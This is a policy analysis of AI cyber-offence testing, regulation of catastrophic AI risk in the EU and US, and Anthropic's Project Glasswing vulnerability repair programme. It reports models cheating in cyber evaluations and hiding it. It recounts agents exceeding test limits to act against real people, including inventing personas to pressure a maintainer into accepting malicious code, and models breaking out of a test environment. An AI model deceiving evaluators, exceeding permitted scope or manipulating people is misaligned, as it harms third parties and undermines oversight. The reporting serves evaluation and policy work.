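The missing alarms matter a great deal because a failed attempt on a range uses only tokens, so a model that succeeds three times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries. On a monitored network, the first failure may end the attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each of the 32 steps, an attacker who could otherwise finish every time would succeed only about 19% of the time, and one who would otherwise finish three times in ten would succeed about 6% of the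 time. AISI hasn't measured such a detection rate, and real rates will vary widely.

Some evidence suggests that models are weak at avoiding detection. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, scores evasion separately from other skills. GPT-5.5 averaged 98% on its simulated network attacks but 54% on evasion. Five months later, the much stronger GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the attacks and 52% on evasion, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If those tasks are representative, a range without defenders tests skills that models have nearly mastered and omits one on which they have not improved.

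Results from OpenAI's own ranges suggest the opposite. One range includes detection software and temporarily locks out an intruder who sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 beat it, which two earlier models had not done. But OpenAI counted a single success in sixteen trials as a pass, so the result shows that the model can get past some defences, not that it does so reliably.

Tests on hardened software (software with extra protection against attack) have also had mixed results. OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser without suggesting any ideas to it. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI therefore rated the model "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety policy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also found a meaningful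 risk to real systems, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Neither set of tests shows what would happen on a network that people are monitoring.

In July 2026, AISI engineers tested several leading models on a copy of the institute's own research platform, including its actual detection systems. This environment was somewhat closer to a real network than those in earlier tests. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing, which is useful to defenders, but finding a weakness does not show that a model could exploit it unnoticed.

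Outsiders have criticised the test's openness as well as its realism. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, objected that nobody had openly audited the prompts and set-up behind the Mythos Preview result. Jowers was writing for Airbus Protect, which sells security services and has a commercial interest in the debate, but the objection is reasonable. AISI has published a paper describing its ranges, and the American centre has since worked with it on one of them, but neither is an independent audit.

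An audit would be useful because models sometimes cheat in tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (21 July 2026) found that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of a cyber test, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the test software. The models often didn't admit it when asked. AISI staff read the records of each published evaluation by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the scores.

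A week later, an accident provided some evidence about how models fare against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs on two ranges with seven models. In ten of them, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

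Ordinary caution stopped the most serious attempts, which is mildly reassuring about defended targets, but AISI thought that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on alert people rather than technical barriers. AISI had also given some agents faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. It had given agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring.

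AISI had already begun building ranges with active defences before the incident. The scores published so far are evidence about poorly protected organisations, of which there are many, but much weaker evidence about a bank or a power company with a competent security team.

### How AISI publishes chemical and biological findings

AISI publishes less detail about chemistry and biology than about cyber. For cyber, it names each model and gives its score, often within weeks of release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents chemical and biological results as trends across many models, so readers can learn that abilities are rising without learning which model would help an attacker most. The drawback is that outsiders can't connect a result to the release of a particular model.

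AISI's more specific biological publications mostly concern safeguards. In October 2026, for instance, it reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The method worked, but further training could undo it. The section on biological misuse covers the evidence on how much AI models help people do dangerous laboratory work.

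## Threat models in EU and California rules

The European Union and California list risks in published rules for AI companies, so changing a list takes a public procedure. British and American officials can change what they test for by revising a mandate or a research plan. Companies do much of the testing under the EU and California rules, and they are the first to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

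The EU's rules come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most advanced models on the European market, such as OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to the drafters' statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Act defines systemic risk very broadly, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that describes one way to comply. The Commission released it in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers safety and security.

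### Four risks that every signatory must assess

A company that signs the Code must always consider four risks, even if its own analysis would not have picked them out.

Two of the risks involve attackers. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers attacks and accidents that a model helps to cause. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. In both cases, a model adds risk if it makes the harm much easier for malicious people to attempt or much worse when they succeed, so a provider has to consider experts as well as amateurs.

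Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without a human attacker. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. For example, a chatbot could shift voters' opinions over many conversations without their noticing.

Three of the Code's four risks resemble the examples in President Biden's 2023 order, and manipulation is the main addition. The drafters took other countries' approaches into account. The Code's descriptions are fuller than the American centre's short list of subjects, but they don't specify an attacker. "Malicious actors" could be anyone, and each provider has to fill in the detail.

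### Criteria for identifying other risks

Providers must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. They start from five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes, risks to non-human welfare, and sexual images of children.

A candidate risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Six further characteristics strengthen the case, such as harm that arrives faster than anyone can respond, harm that is hard to reverse, and harm that a few people can inflict on many.

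These criteria would exclude some serious problems. For example, if a model gives poor medical advice but much weaker models give equally poor advice, the risk does not depend on advanced abilities. The criteria still leave plenty of room for judgement. The Code doesn't define how large a "significant impact" is, so two providers could reasonably produce different lists for the same model.

### The steps from scenario to decision

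Suppose a provider has built the flaw-finding AI model from the earlier example and already has cyber offence on its list. The provider must write at least one scenario of how the harm could happen. One scenario might be that the five-person gang uses the model to find a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run, then locks all the hospitals' files in one weekend. The Code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, but doesn't specify how many scenarios or how much detail.

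The provider then gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models, and uses it to design the tests. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, so a test with a much smaller budget than the gang's would fall short. Testers should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. That is probably longer than the "brief window" an AISI staff member described.

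Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider searched early and found nobody suitable, or the model is no riskier than an older "safe reference model". The provider compares the two models' risks partly by their scores on lightweight benchmarks. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

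After testing, the provider models how the harm could unfold and estimates its probability and severity. Samwald and colleagues call this "risk modelling" and note that many people use "threat modelling" for the same thing. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a single word such as "moderate".

The provider compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's abilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For the hospital scenario, one tier might begin when the model builds working attacks on a fifth of the test programs, and the next when it does so on half. The provider must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers might defeat.

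If the provider finds the risk acceptable, it can release the model. If not, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Before release, it must complete a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and when that reasoning would fail. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check what the scores mean. After release, the provider must keep monitoring how people use the model.

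The Code's procedure is more complete than any the American government has published for its own tests. Its main weakness is that the company decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the step Stelling and colleagues found companies weakest at. The company must justify its choice to the AI Office, but the Code gives the Office no figure to compare it with.

### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act binds all of them, whether or not they signed. The European Commission (2025) presents the chapter as a way for providers to comply with the Act. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but a company that hasn't signed must show in another way that it meets the same obligations.

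The obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers are much stronger than those of AISI or the American testing centre, which both depend on voluntary agreements.

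The evaluation unit is small for its task, with 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office also relies on others to tell it about problems. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

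The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent incidents. The questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what each company had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

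No fine or order to withdraw a model had become public by early December. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders to ask for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs its own means of checking, because the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. This criticism is fair, since an information request can show that a company followed its procedure, but checking whether the results were right requires running the tests again.

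### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk with numbers. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". A developer's building, storing, using or deploying of a model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

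- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the law excludes harm from information that is already public, harm from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

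California's wording on cyberattacks is narrow. If the gang of five directs the AI model at each stage of its attack on the hospitals, the attack probably falls outside the definition because people are overseeing it. It would count if the gang gave the model one instruction and left it to work alone. The EU's Code covers both cases. California's definition also requires the damage to come from a "single incident", so two hundred separate attacks could cause $10 million in damage each, or $2 billion in total, without any of them reaching the threshold.

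The numbers specify how severe the harm must be, but not how probable. A "foreseeable and material" risk could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and developers can disagree about that far more than about whether 50 deaths is a catastrophe. Legislators did debate the severity. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

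California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and gives the state no power to block a model. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state.

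### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have borrowed heavily from California's rules. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have made the largest developers publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk and hire independent verification organisations to audit them. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the authorities, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

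The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). Supporters wanted one national standard instead of differing state laws, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and industry, civil society and labour groups objected too.

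In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on advanced models into a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk keeps California's numbers and most of California's wording but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the weapons clause. This addition would probably cover the gang even if its members directed every step, as long as the AI model gave them help that was not publicly available.

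The bill also sets a baseline for that comparison by excluding information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's free model gives the same one. This would slow the process described earlier, in which each release raises the baseline for the next. The clause on weapons is less clear, since help from a free model might count as "publicly available".

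Auditors under this bill would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, an average of 100 deaths, and is also likely to save 300 lives through better medicine. The model would pass on a simple count of lives. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths would reject that result, and the bill doesn't specify which method an auditor should use.

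The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

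An order could cover development and internal use as well as release, and would normally extend to altered copies of the model. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, a model could present such a risk today even if nobody was planning an attack. A court might read the words more narrowly, but only after the model had been suspended for some weeks.

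### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

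The draft's procedure differs from the FRONTIER Act's more than its definition does. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

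| | EU Code | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four | The same four, plus cyber | Biological |
| Cyberattack | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks without human oversight | Attacks without human oversight, or help with a cyber weapon | Covered |
| Loss of control | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
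| Manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Who can block a model | European Commission | Nobody | Commerce Secretary | Federal court |

Safety advocates immediately criticized the draft. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would require a licence and revoke it if models the evaluator had approved proved unsafe. But it would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits, which would remove another reason to be careful.

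Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. This is a good point, though the judge would first have to find an imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion. Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law, because states and their courts could no longer suspend one on these grounds.

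Timing may matter more than the wording. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can issue an order before arguing its case, whereas Anthropic's draft requires it to win in court first. A few days in court may be tolerable if the model runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, that delay could make the case pointless, because published weights can't be recalled.

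Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted, and a court hearing is a protection against an official who blocks a model for political reasons. He also thinks the draft handles company security and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does. A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

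### Arguments for and against published lists

Devin Lynch, the former White House cyber official, wanted the American testing centre to publish what it was testing for, and the EU's Code comes close to doing that. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A company can read the chapter before training begins and budget for the right tests.

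Outsiders can also object to a published list. California's legislators lowered their threshold from 100 people to 50 while the bill was public, and Anthropic agreed to change its draft within days of the leak. Nobody outside government can object to the details of the cyber threshold that now applies to American models, because it is classified.

Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objects to rules that cannot keep up with the technology, and argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten those standards. The Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws for three years. If AISI's February 2026 estimate held, the length of cyber task that AI models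 can complete would double more than seven times in that period.

So far, the choice of subjects has held up better than this objection suggests. The EU's drafters put cyber offence on their list nine months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and nobody had to amend the Code when that model appeared. Test methods and numerical thresholds go out of date much faster. The FRONTIER Act would let officials revise the requirements for company frameworks every year, but they could raise, not lower, the computing threshold that decides which models the law covers. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, officials would have no power to extend the law to those models.

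The EU's drafters dealt with the problem through broad wording. They ask readers to interpret the Code by its purpose, so that it stays relevant as AI develops, and they leave providers to define the risk tiers. The drawback, as with vague company policies, is that whoever interprets the words makes the decision. In the EU, the provider interprets them first, and 36 officials may then check that interpretation if they have time.

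## Claude Mythos Preview and the repair of critical software

Anthropic chose to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public in April 2026 without a regulator ordering it to. It gave access to organisations that build or protect widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

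The plan was for these organisations to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good model. Anthropic has since published enough figures to show how much was fixed.

### The threat model Anthropic gave

Anthropic was worried that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, largely without human help. During testing, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video tool that many other programs use. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine separate steps into a complete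 attack.

Few people have the skill to find software flaws, which is one reason many stay hidden for years. Anthropic argued that AI models had sharply reduced the cost and expertise required. It named two kinds of attacker: states such as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and smaller-scale attackers who target a single hospital or school. It estimated that cybercrime was costing perhaps $500 billion a year.

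This threat model is clear about the ability and the targets but vague about the attackers. Anthropic didn't estimate the marginal risk from each kind of attacker. That risk is probably larger for amateurs than for states.

The case for a head start depended mostly on timing. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and feared that some would release them carelessly. Its co-founder Jack Clark told a conference that Mythos was not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026). If he was right, withholding it could only delay wider access to such capabilities. Anthropic also didn't think it could release the model safely, writing in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

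### Government briefings and the choice of partners

Anthropic briefed several government bodies about the model. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), they included NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, while some other agencies were using it. In June, Defense One (2026) relayed a report that access was imminent, so CISA missed about two months of the head start.

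Tangermann's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* reported that members of the Trump administration opposed a plan to expand access, citing security concerns. On 2 June, after what it described as several weeks of close work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included more organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic chose partners whose software, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly joined too.

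Each new partner also makes it more likely that the model reaches the wrong people. The White House complained that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the recipient was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any threat of export controls.

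Anthropic kept widening access, and within six months it had moved from a hand-picked list to an application process. In August it offered more defenders the cyber abilities of a later model, Mythos 5, and created a $35 million fund of usage credits for repairing open-source software, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model* (2026). In October it announced that Glasswing members would move into its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

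### From 23,019 candidates to 75 repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic gave few details about the partners' flaws, because publishing them before a fix reaches users would help attackers, but it published much more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The figures below come from Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

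| Stage | Number | Part of which earlier group? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | — |
| High or critical in the model's own rating | 6,202 | The 23,019 |
| Checked by a person | 1,752 | The 6,202 |
| Real | 1,587 | The 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The 1,587 |
| High or critical and reported to maintainers | 530 | No single group |
| Patched | 75 | The 530 |

In the first five rows, each group is part of the one above it. Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. They found that 9% of the flaws they checked were not real, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the remaining 62% to the full group of 6,202 and predicted nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That prediction assumes the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, so it is too high if the firms began with the clearest cases.

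The 530 reported flaws include some that are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports without checking them first, and it had sent them 1,129. The model rated 175 of these high or critical, and Anthropic's counting method includes such flaws in the 530 based on the model's rating alone. Anthropic also had 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. Added to the 530, these make 1,357, which is 263 more than the 1,094. The unchecked reports account for 175 of the difference. The other 88 may be flaws that the model rated lower and a checker then upgraded, but Anthropic doesn't explain them.

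Dividing 530 by 1,094 therefore does not give the share of confirmed flaws that Anthropic had reported. The last two rows can be compared, and they show that maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure: many maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy allowed them, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much work.

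### Ninety days and a shortage of maintainers

The usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw pressures the software maker to fix it. If the maker releases a patch sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the release before publishing the flaw, so that users have time to install the patch.

Anthropic reported that high or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This could be consistent with a patch rate of 14%, because the average presumably includes only finished repairs and so leaves out flaws that maintainers have not yet looked at, however long those have waited.

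Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. For each vulnerability report, they must reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else, and release it. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports when Anthropic's better ones arrived, and several asked the company to slow down.

A bad vulnerability report can take as long to check as a good one. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), his project spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos Preview and ended up with only one, of low severity. Since late October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because it had been receiving too many private ones to handle.

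Deadlines are nevertheless getting shorter. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, would shorten the time it waits before publishing a flaw to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it expects attackers to find more of those flaws too. It also dropped the extra 30 days it allowed for installing a patch, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

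Three days later, Anthropic cut its own disclosure window to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reason, that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

Suppose a maintainer needs 60 days on average to produce a fix, and an attacker with a similar model needs 180 days on average to find the same flaw. If both times vary as Commey's model assumes, the attacker has a 39% chance of finding the flaw within 90 days and a 15% chance within 30. But shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 also lowers the maintainer's chance of having a fix ready, from 78% to 39%. A shorter deadline therefore protects users only if it speeds up repairs or if users can protect themselves in some other way.

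Google is phasing in the change because software makers warned that a sudden one would expose users to unfixed flaws. Some makers might also have given up on the deadline entirely. To ease the pressure, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* provides for sending a suggested patch where possible, agreeing a pace before sending many reports, and granting a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress. In November Anthropic admitted that it had yet to publish some serious flaws that were past the old 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

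### The figures since May

Anthropic's public dashboard counts flaws of every severity, so its totals differ from the 530 and 75 above. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to an open-source security mailing list. The newest totals are for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
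|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are patching far more flaws than they were in the spring, but Anthropic is reporting new ones faster than maintainers patch them. The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, and the number without one has tripled.

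Part of the rise in the patched share comes from a change in counting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that by November the company had stopped counting reports that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn. Its public ledger then listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Adding all of these back to the reported total would make the patched share about 9%, so the improvement since May is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table.

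Checking is still a bottleneck. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other flaws were already known, and Anthropic says it and the firms haven't had the capacity to report many of the rest. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports straight to projects that ask for them. By then Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidates and reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

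OSS Scanner gets reports out sooner because maintainers, rather than paid firms, check them. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Stenberg's curl team assessed 25 reports from Anthropic this autumn and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The outside firms, by contrast, judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Curl is one project and may not be typical, but the 94% covers only findings that a firm had reviewed, so it is a poor guide to what maintainers will find in unchecked reports.

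### Why the sequence suits software, and where it fails

Releasing a model to defenders first suits software because software flaws can usually be patched, and anyone can copy a finished patch with almost no effort. The ability that makes the model dangerous also lets defenders find flaws, which they must do before they can fix them. Many partners now use the model to write patches too.

Repair works best when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model. Companies that used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from its open-source scan largely to these companies fixing their own software, whereas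 open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. But it has not said how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws have been fixed, so outsiders cannot calculate a repair rate for the main part of the programme.

Anthropic's count of patched flaws doesn't measure how many machines have installed the patches. Organisations have good reason to test an update before installing it. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. But testing also gives attackers more time to use the flaw.

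Some equipment is very hard to update. Faulty chips can stay in service for decades, and the software in critical infrastructure often can't be changed within a month, so Anthropic's new policy lets the company agree a separate timetable with the maker. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic also started a programme with 11 firms in October to help protect industrial control equipment. For such equipment, the useful result of a head start may be a way to isolate the machine rather than a patch.

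Organisations outside the programme benefit when a partner repairs software that they also use. A hospital that runs Linux, for example, benefits from every Linux fix it installs. But software makers cannot patch a hospital's reused passwords or badly configured machines. Someone has to check the hospital's own systems for these problems, and the hospital may not have anyone to do it.

### The case for differential access

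Some researchers had proposed a programme much like Glasswing a year before it began. In *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare article, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe their May 2025 report, which introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The report suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all three of which became Glasswing partners.

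The case for giving selected organisations early access to a model rests on two claims, that AI can find software flaws faster than people can fix them and that this ability will spread whatever any one developer does. A developer can still decide who gets a new model first. If it chooses organisations whose repairs protect many others, those organisations can make widely used software safer before attackers catch up.

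Ee and Kraprayoon think Glasswing does only half of what is needed. Keeping a model from attackers gives defenders time, but defenders also need help to use it. They want governments to decide which defenders to help first, such as power and water utilities or security companies that serve thousands of customers. They say someone then has to turn the models into tools that a water utility can run safely, and put engineers inside organisations that cannot hire their own. They don't expect the market to do this, because hospitals and port authorities are a small and fragmented group of customers. They point to an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch software flaws in hospitals.

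They also admit that restricted access has drawbacks. It delays the benefits of a new model, makes the developer's claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those that have the best AI and those that do not. OpenAI has tried to reduce this divide by giving more defenders access, with safeguards that vary by user. This reaches more of the organisations that need help, but it also makes it more likely that an attacker will be given access.

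The figures on open-source repair support Ee and Kraprayoon's main point. Access to the model produced far more reports than maintainers could handle, so a longer head start would achieve little without more people to do the repairs.

### Large firms and marketing

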